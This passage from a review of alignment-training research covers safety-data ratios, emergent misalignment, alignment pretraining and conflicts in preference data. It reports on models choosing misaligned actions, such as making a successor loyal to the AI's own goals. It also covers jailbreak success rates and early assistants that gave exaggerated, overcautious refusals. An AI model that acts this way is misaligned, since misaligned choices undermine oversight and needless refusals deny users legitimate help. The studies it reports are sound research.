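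| DataRx selection from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

At the same ratio, random examples from Aegis made every model safer, while random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples in BeaverTails. In one, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food. The Llama model refused, but the dataset's reference answer began to explain how to do it, so training on that example would teach the model to comply.

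DataRx tries to find examples that supply a refusal the model lacks. It works as follows:

1. Collect 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers that comply, and average the model's internal representations of each group.
2. For any request and response, calculate a refusal score, which is higher when the representation is closer to the average refusal than to the average compliant answer.
3. For each candidate example, score the dataset's response and the model's own response to the same request.
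4. Subtract the second score from the first, and select the examples with the largest differences.

In the insect example, the dataset's answer scored −0.11 and the model's own refusal scored 0.16, a difference of −0.27, so the example ranked near the bottom. For a request for ways to deface Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's suggestions scored −0.10. The difference of 0.24 put that example near the top.

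Much of DataRx's improvement over random selection comes from filtering out unsuitable examples, and ranking the rest appears to add more. DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, while random selection also draws other kinds of example. Another method in the comparison applies the same filter but spreads its choices evenly over categories of harm. With BeaverTails, this method gave Llama an attack success rate of 27.9%, compared with 59.2% for random selection and 13.7% for DataRx. It still left Llama less safe than using no safety data, which gave 20.2%.

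Zhang and colleagues then varied the ratio while fine-tuning on GSM8K's mathematics problems. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Changes that lowered the attack success rate generally raised over-refusal. With random examples from BeaverTails, a larger share of safety data made the models less safe. With Aegis, a few examples lowered the attack success rate considerably, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm, so the models overfitted to them.

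The amount of safety data needed also depends on the training settings and the starting model. Raising the learning rate tenfold usually improved task performance but weakened safety much more. Mistral began with an attack success rate of 65.5% on one test set, compared with 12.8% for Llama, so it needed safety data to teach refusals as well as preserve them.

### An early comparison of 0%, 15% and 100%

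In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages on three mixtures, with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. They chose 15% as a realistic share and the other two as extremes.

With 15% safety data, SFT reduced harmful answers by 56.6% relative to the starting model. SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7% and won 71% of comparisons with the starting model on general requests, so the model became both safer and more useful. DPO without SFT won only 48% of the general comparisons.

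This doesn't show that 15% was the best share. The mixtures had 60,000, 35,457 and 5,457 examples, so the amount of general data changed along with the share of safety data. The 15% and 100% mixtures contained about the same number of safety examples and differed mainly in the 30,000 general examples added to the 15% mixture. The main results measure harmful answers and general quality, but not over-refusal.

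The kind of safety data made a large difference at the same 15% share. Aakanksha and colleagues separated global harms, which people recognise everywhere, from local harms, which depend on a culture or its history. After SFT and DPO, a model whose safety data covered only local harms gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the global prompts, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 12.9% for a model whose safety data covered both kinds. When people rated a sample of the answers from the SFT and DPO model, they found 30.5% harmful, while GPT-4 found 14.4%. A developer who sets the share of safety data to meet a target such as "under 15% harmful" could therefore choose a different share depending on the judge.

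### Incorrect answers in fine-tuning data

Researchers have also varied the share of bad data. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers about code and health in different proportions. They looked for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active as the share of incorrect data rose, and the increase was already visible at 5%. They suggest using this feature to detect suspicious training data.

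The 5% result shows that a small share of incorrect answers in the training data can make an internal feature measurably more active. This can happen before the model's answers change, so the result doesn't mean that 4% is safe or that 5% makes a model harmful.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where persona features come from. In four open models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. In previously aligned models, strengthening a single feature directly caused up to 62% of answers to be misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens features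 the model had already learned. If so, the effect of a given share of bad examples would also depend on pretraining.

### Toxic text in pretraining data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reason for caution about removing all toxic text from pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4's filtered web pages and added posts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. They varied the toxic share from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of clean text the same.

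More toxic data generally made the untreated models more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, after two kinds of later training. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of benign and toxic statements about demographic groups.

| Toxic share of pretraining data | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
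| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The best share of toxic data in pretraining was 10% to 15%, but the share mattered far more with DPO than with SFT. On a second set of prompts, the score after DPO was 29.7 with clean pretraining data and 13.0 with 10% toxic data.

The researchers' explanation is that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and has to represent more concepts than it has room to keep separate. Rare concepts therefore overlap with others. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with that of a harmless concept. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless direction. If more toxic examples reduce the overlap to 0.4, the same push moves it only 0.4 units along the harmless direction. In a small artificial experiment, adding examples of a rare feature did reduce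 its overlap with others.

Li and colleagues used this idea to reduce toxicity by steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it writes. With clean pretraining data, strong steering gave a toxicity score of 19.8 and a loss on ordinary text of 2.88. With 10% toxic data, medium steering gave a toxicity score of 8.2 and a similar loss of 2.85. This is good evidence of a better trade-off for this model, but the researchers say developers should find the right share of toxic data by experiment. They used toxic data from one forum and a small model, and toxicity is only one kind of harm.

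This finding is compatible with the work on emergent misalignment because the undesirable data came at different stages of training. The toxic posts came before training that discouraged toxicity, and the model could learn them as one kind of text among many, whereas the incorrect answers came during fine-tuning, when models learn from the examples how to respond. A 10% share of undesirable data can therefore have quite different effects at the two stages.

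### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add good examples during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, they used lists of terms to remove most discussion of AI. The other two had the ordinary data plus synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems chose harmful actions in one model's documents and well-behaved actions in the other's.

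They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios taken from articles, and the researchers held back the 1,503 taken from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

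| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation, given the result on the held-back scenarios.

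The advantage lasted through SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of the scenarios that had matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which resembles the result for toxic text.

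Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents later, in a final stage of 1 billion tokens that included about 500 million tokens of them. After SFT and DPO, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about 5.5 billion tokens of such documents throughout training. The results were nearly the same with about a tenth of the document tokens, but the documents made up 50% of the final stage, compared with 1% of the full run. A developer who copied only the percentage, without the number of tokens, could therefore get either design badly wrong.

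The added documents lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The largest drops were on reasoning. The score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell from 66% to 55% for the model trained on the documents throughout. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools. The later training didn't include reinforcement learning, and the added documents didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. The study used a share of about 1% in its main comparison and didn't test a range of others, so it is stronger evidence for adding such documents than for that particular share.

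### Whether there is a general safety ratio

The evidence doesn't support a general ratio of safety data to skills data. In the DataRx experiments, 1% of safety data made the same model much safer or much less safe, depending on the dataset. The 15% in the multilingual study was chosen because it was realistic, without a search for the best value. The 10% to 15% figure for toxic pretraining text applies to a different kind of data at a different stage.

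The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of examples. One percent is about 72 safety examples for the 7,168 mathematics problems in the DataRx experiments, but would be 21,500 for the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used for SFT. Their SFT mixture had 150,000 safety examples, or 7%, and their DPO data had 26,000 safety pairs, or nearly 10%. But these examples dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI was slightly more likely to choose misaligned actions than before.

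Developers have to choose the amount of safety data by testing. They can keep the task data fixed, add increasing numbers of checked safety examples, and measure task performance, attack success and over-refusal each time. If over-refusal becomes unacceptable while attack success is still too high, they need different safety examples or more harmless requests worded like harmful ones, because adding more of the same data is likely to make over-refusal worse.

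## How preference data come to contradict each other

Two preference datasets can give the same pair of responses opposite labels, and no model can agree with both. Pretraining text can't conflict in this way, since a model can learn to predict both web pages and code.

Conflicts have four common sources, which often overlap:

- Opposite labels: the same or comparable responses have opposite labels, sometimes by mistake.
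- Different criteria: one dataset rewards helpfulness, for example, and another rewards harmlessness or brevity.
- Different annotators: people with the same instructions prefer different responses.
- Different prompts: one dataset contains mostly everyday questions and another mostly harmful requests, so the preferred responses look very different.

Preference data push a model in directly opposed directions only when comparable responses receive opposite labels. Different criteria or different annotators can produce such labels. Preferences that differ between prompts need not conflict, because a model can learn to answer everyday questions and refuse harmful requests. But training on one kind of prompt can change how the model responds to the other.

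*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives examples of response pairs in which each response is better on some criteria and worse on others. One prompt asks for a senator's home address. A response that gives an address scores 10.09 points higher on helpfulness than a refusal, but 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. Another prompt asks for help with a phishing website. Both responses decline, but the one that also offers legitimate guidance scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. The conflict is less meaningful in a third example, where one response follows the requested format and does better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while the other does better only on complexity and verbosity.

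If a developer turned these scores into preference pairs, each criterion would contribute one label per pair. The labels would not show that the senator's address gains 10 points on one criterion and loses 45 on the other.

### The ratio of labels acts as a vote

Suppose many people compare a brief answer with a thorough one, and 60% prefer the brief answer. If d is the brief answer's score minus the thorough answer's score, the Bradley–Terry chance of preferring the brief answer is P = 1 / (1 + e^−d), and the average loss is

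−0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

Each label for the brief answer pushes d up by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and each label for the thorough answer pushes it down by an amount proportional to P. The total push is

0.6 × (1 − P) − 0.4 × P = 0.6 − P

At the start, if both answers have the same score, P is 0.5. The upward push is 0.30 and the downward push is 0.20, so d rises. It stops at P = 0.6, where both pushes equal 0.24. The learned gap is then

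d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

In a neural network, both pushes move the weights along the gradient of d, but in opposite directions. Researchers often compare gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Opposite labels on the same pair produce gradients with a cosine similarity of exactly −1.

A model trained only to maximise the learned score will always give the brief answer, although 40% of people prefer the thorough one. A 51% majority would have the same effect, even though the two scores would differ by only 0.04. The size of the majority matters more in methods that keep the model close to its starting point. DPO multiplies the odds of a brief answer by 1.5^(1/β) when 60% of labels favour it. If the model gives only these two answers and is equally likely to give either at the start, it ends up answering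 briefly 60% of the time with β = 1, 79% with β = 0.3 and 98% with β = 0.1.

The same arithmetic applies when the labels come from two datasets. Suppose every label in the first dataset favours brevity and every label in the second favours thoroughness. If 60% of the pairs come from the first dataset, the gap is 0.41. If 40% do, the gap is −0.41 and the model always answers thoroughly. Changing the mixture therefore reverses the model's behaviour even though every label stays the same. If instead 80% of the labels in the first dataset and 30% in the second favour brevity, the reversal happens when the first dataset makes up 40% of the mixture, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

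A single score also can't show who disagrees. In the 60:40 example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 for a model with no preference. If the reward model's input included each label's group, the loss could fall close to zero. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *MiCRo* that when labels come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no choice of reward function can remove. Their lower bound on the loss grows as the groups' average preferences move further apart.

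### Borda count and average benefit

A vote among annotators settles a disagreement only when the reward model can't infer from its input which preference applies. If people who prefer brief answers mostly ask quick factual questions, for example, the model can learn from the prompt when to favour brevity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity and the criterion they used.

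Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry model provably ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to another available response. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them.

When people compare two responses, the one with more votes gets the higher learned score. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from response B, while the other 40% gain nothing from A and 10 from B. A gets 60% of the labels and so scores higher, but its average benefit is 0.6, compared with 4 for B.

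If the minority gained 0.5 from B instead of 10, the labels would be the same, but the average benefit of B would be 0.2 and A would be the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

Their own example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

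With more than two responses, the Borda count winner can also differ from the majority's choice. Suppose everyone likes a third response, C, less than B.

| Response | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average benefit | Average chance of being preferred to another response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 70% |
| C | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, even though 60% of people still prefer A to B. People always prefer B to C, so B gains more from comparisons with C than A does. Developers can therefore change which response scores highest by changing the alternatives they include.

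Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the figure for B would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to do this.

Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response in the same way and meets some mild conditions. Borda count also tends to give less weight to very large benefits and harms. That hurts the students who need the grant, but it can protect other users from a small group with extreme preferences.

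### How often criteria disagree

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) counted conflicts between helpfulness and other criteria in HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. For each pair of responses, they checked whether the one rated more helpful was also rated higher on the other criterion, excluding ties.

They then trained models using a version of DPO that balances two criteria, and tried several balances for each pair. The last column shows whether both scores improved.

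| Dataset | Criterion compared with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Balances at which both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 6.7% | All |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% | Two of five |
| HelpSteer | Longer answers | 22.6% | One |
| HelpSteer | Shorter answers | 77.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 16.4% | None |
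| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 18.1% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 19.2% | None |

The figures for longer and shorter answers come from the same ratings and add up to 100%. In HelpSteer, longer answers were usually rated more helpful, so rewarding brevity contradicts the helpfulness ratings in most pairs.

The conflict rate predicted the results well for HelpSteer but not for UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback models wrote long, repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent trade-off may have come from how the models wrote rather than from the criteria. Tsoi and Dönmez trained only one model for each setting, so chance could also explain some of the differences.

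A high conflict rate doesn't always mean that a model must sacrifice one criterion for another. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports how often two reward models rank a pair of responses in the same order. In dialogue, they disagreed systematically, and improving one objective usually made the other worse. In summarisation, they agreed about half the time, as unrelated criteria would on random pairs, but a single response can still be good on two unrelated criteria. For one pair of summarisation criteria, even training a separate model for each weighting of the two produced little variation in the scores.

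Some conflicts also come from the responses being compared. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) describes a method that generates a new response when two criteria favor different responses in a pair. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored significantly better on both criteria. On BeaverTails, they improved harmlessness but lowered helpfulness by 0.4.

### How often people disagree

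Annotators often choose different responses even when they are given the same instructions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets made up mostly of real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight or a tie. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high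 disagreement, so developers who use it see less conflict than the annotators produced.

The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. The table lists the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
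| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements are about what people want, so more labels would measure the split more accurately but not remove it. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one person's preferences can change over time or with the situation. Developers need repeated labels from the same person to distinguish such changes from disagreement between people.

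Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses was almost no help in identifying pairs that divide people, although in theory the gap should be smaller for those pairs. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Majority voting is part of the reason. Many developers combine the labels for each pair before training, so a three-to-two split becomes the same label as a unanimous vote. But Zhang and colleagues got similar results when they trained on every individual label. Each pair has only a few labels, so the model probably relies heavily on what it learned from other pairs.

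A reward model that predicted HelpSteer2's five-point ratings also had this problem. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

Labelling preference pairs with a language model rather than people would make a dataset look consistent, but it would hide people's disagreements and record only the model's choices. On MultiPref, a model acting as judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

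### When the prompts differ

Two datasets can teach different preferences even if they don't compare the same responses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares MultiPref and PRISM, which focuses on topics involving values, with data from online chatbot arenas. Annotators appeared to favour polite responses in MultiPref and PRISM, but not in the arena data. The arena annotators also did little to encourage less harmful responses.

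These differences may come from the prompts as well as the annotators. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that factual claims dominate HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more content about morality, relationships and how people see themselves. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. For example, if the two responses in every pair have the same length, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer brevity.

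HH-RLHF helps test how much the prompts matter. Anthropic's annotators judged one part of the data by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, a June 2026 study of sequential training, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues looked for direct contradictions between samples of up to 9,000 training pairs from each part. They found no pairs with flipped labels, and only 0.86% of prompts appeared in both. They searched for exact matches, so they could have missed reworded prompts, but most of the conflict doesn't come from opposite labels on the same pair.

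Pooling the two parts still causes problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse.

| Training labels | Jailbreaks for which the model preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
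| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label judged helpfulness nearly as well as the specialist, but it ranked the harmful response higher in a quarter of the jailbreaks. These prompts are difficult because the harmful response is often more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. The two parts of the dataset rarely contain conflicting labels for the same prompt, but they can support different answers to a new prompt that resembles prompts in both.

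Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each response, to measure how much the hidden criterion mattered. In one version, the prompt and response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data, and only 53% for the pooled data.

### Measuring conflict by lost accuracy

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a measure of conflict that doesn't require two criteria to label the same pairs:

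1. Train a reward model on the whole dataset and measure its accuracy on each criterion.
2. Make a copy for each criterion, and train it further on that criterion's data alone.
3. Record how much accuracy each copy loses on the other criteria, counting any gain as zero.
4. Square the losses and average them.

Suppose further training on helpfulness lowers accuracy on harmlessness by 10 percentage points, and further training on harmlessness lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 8. The measure is then (10² + 8²)/2 = 82.

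Wu and colleagues report 85.04 for HH-RLHF and 67.23 for UltraFeedback. They then used GPT-4 to reorganise UltraFeedback into Hummer, a dataset with six criteria: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 rated the responses on all six, and the researchers assigned each pair to the criterion on which the two responses' ratings differed most. Hummer scored 14.35, and a filtered version trained with adjusted sampling weights scored 9.62.

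By these figures, conflict in the older datasets is about 5 to 9 times as high as in Hummer, rather than the 8 to 10 times that the paper claims. Squaring the losses also makes the difference look larger. If the accuracies are in percentage points, the square roots give typical losses of about 9 points for HH-RLHF, 8 for UltraFeedback and 3 to 4 for the versions of Hummer.

The measure shows how easily specialising a reward model on one criterion reduces its accuracy on the others. In HH-RLHF, the reward model preferred the harmful response for 46.2% of jailbreaks. Further training on helpfulness raised that share by 6.2 points, while further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points. But a loss of accuracy doesn't prove that labels contradict each other, because a model can also forget a criterion it is no longer trained on.

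### Training on one objective after another

Bhandari and colleagues studied this kind of forgetting in a language model instead of a reward model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one objective and then on a second, without including the first objective's data again. They did this in both orders for four combinations of objectives:

- HH-RLHF, with helpful and harmless responses to largely different prompts
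- HelpSteer2, with verbosity (more detail) and coherence
- PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness and a very strong harmlessness signal, because many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer
- UltraFeedback, with instruction following and honesty, which often favour the same responses

The table shows how the second stage affected the first objective. The margin measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred responses than it did before any of this training. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model moved towards the preferred response, so 50% means no overall change.

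| Data | Order of training | Margin on the first objective, before and after the second stage | Accuracy on the first objective, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
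| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on a second objective weakened the first without erasing it. Helpfulness lost 69% of its margin when harmlessness was trained second, and harmlessness lost 24% in the opposite order. Even before the second stage, training on harmlessness alone left the model's accuracy on helpfulness at 38.1%, well below the neutral 50%. Training on helpfulness alone lowered accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%. Objectives can therefore conflict even when their datasets contain no flipped labels.

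On HelpSteer2, both objectives also got weaker, but the averages hide some of the change. Bhandari and colleagues separately tracked the model's average preference per token on individual pairs. This improved for 61% of the verbosity pairs after coherence training, even though accuracy on verbosity fell.

Results on PKU-SafeRLHF show how much the strength of the signal matters. When a model was trained on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, it retained its harmlessness, and its margin on harmlessness even increased. In the reverse order, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 9.9 points while the average margin rose. This can happen when a few pairs improve a lot and many get slightly worse. For example, if the margin rises by 10 on one pair and falls by 1 on each of three others, the average rises by 1.75. Bhandari and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy better evidence of what happened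 to helpfulness than the rise in average margin.

On UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%, and later training on honesty improved both. The pairs that the model already judged most confidently gained the most. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, when the model learned harmlessness after helpfulness, the helpfulness pairs it had judged most confidently lost the most.

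The researchers also compared the gradients of the two objectives during the second stage. The average cosine similarity was between −0.007 and 0.028 in all eight runs, whereas opposite labels on the same pair would give −1. They conclude that direct opposition is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses, and suggest gradual drift, differences in signal strength or the absence of the earlier data instead.

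This evidence has limits. Each run included only five to eight measurements, all using a fixed batch of earlier data. They covered only the small trained adapter, which has about 1% as many parameters as the full model. Slight opposition could still add up over hundreds of steps. The experiment also used only one model and one random seed. Because the second stage left out the first objective's data, the experiment can't show how much the model would have retained if it had been trained on both datasets together.

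## The case for pooling preference data in one weighted mixture

Developers who pool preference data combine pairs from every source into one dataset, weight each source, and train a single reward model on it or run DPO once. They argue that much of the apparent conflict between datasets is noise or a difference in prompts. A mistaken label doesn't express anyone's preference, so developers can remove it. Bhandari and colleagues found that the two parts of HH-RLHF share very few prompts and have no flipped labels between them. A capable model can learn to answer a question about cooking and refuse one about poisoning, even if the people who labeled them applied different standards.

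Pooling is also simple. It takes one training run and produces one model to test, and the recipe is a list of sources and amounts that other people can read and change. Nobody has to decide in advance which standard applies to each request, because the model learns that from the prompts.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Anthropic, which collected the HH-RLHF data, ran an early test of this argument. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate tasks for crowdworkers. In one, workers asked a model for help and chose the better of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one.

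The researchers then trained reward models, which they call preference models, on different mixtures of the two kinds of data. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons, and the share of helpfulness data ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. Models trained on both kinds could learn both standards, and the larger models were less sensitive to the exact share.

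Bai and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss on harmlessness pairs by a constant instead of changing the data. Raising the constant from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

They suggest that a reward model may first classify the prompt and then score the responses accordingly. Larger models may be better at classifying prompts. A simple example shows why this classification would make the share less important. Suppose 95% of the helpfulness labels favour a response that complies with the request, while 95% of the harmlessness labels favour a refusal. The table gives the chance that a reward model scores compliance above refusal for a prompt that it classifies as harmful. The model in the second column can't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt, so it scores responses to both in the same way.

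| Helpfulness share of the data | Can't tell prompts apart | Identifies 90% of prompts correctly | Identifies 99% of prompts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 6% |
| 70% | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| 90% | 86% | 50% | 13% |

This argument is weakest for prompts that disguise their purpose, which a model can misjudge even if it handles ordinary requests well. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model trained on both parts of HH-RLHF scored the harmful response higher for far more jailbreaks than the model trained only on the harmlessness part.

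A reward model that has learned both standards can also produce an unhelpful assistant. Early in the project, many of the models that Bai and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score well on harmful prompts, and was easier to learn than being helpful. The labels made this worse because workers had chosen the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request.

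The team partly solved the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This gives pooling some support, since changing the mixture improved the balance, but the researchers also wanted new data in which workers choose the best reply to a harmful request. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the model trained on both kinds of data as significantly more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness data alone.

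Pooling was easier when the added data rewarded an unrelated skill. Bai and colleagues added summary comparisons to the helpful and harmless ones, and large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each type of comparison as models trained on that type alone. They describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as relatively unique.

### UltraMix and the audit behind it

Developers who pool public datasets must also handle unreliable preference labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five open datasets for DPO: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label each prompt by task, difficulty and quality. They then scored both responses with a separate reward model to check whether the preferred one scored higher.

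The reward model's preferences matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs. Agreement was higher for code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot. HelpSteer had further problems, since the two responses to a prompt often received similar scores and the Llama model rated 35% of the prompts as average or worse. In most datasets, preferred responses tended to score higher when the prompt was better written.

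Djuhera and colleagues used these annotations to build UltraMix:

1. Keep pairs with a good or excellent prompt that isn't very easy, and a preferred response that scores higher than the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, drop the pairs whose preferred responses have the lowest scores. The cut-off is the bottom quarter for four datasets and the bottom 80% for Code-Preference-Pairs, to stop code from taking over the mixture.
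3. Remove duplicates, since TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Add 17,000 mathematics and code pairs in which the preferred response scores higher.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring preferred responses, accepting prompts of average quality.

They added the last two groups because the first version did worse than TuluDPO on code and on following precise instructions. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks.

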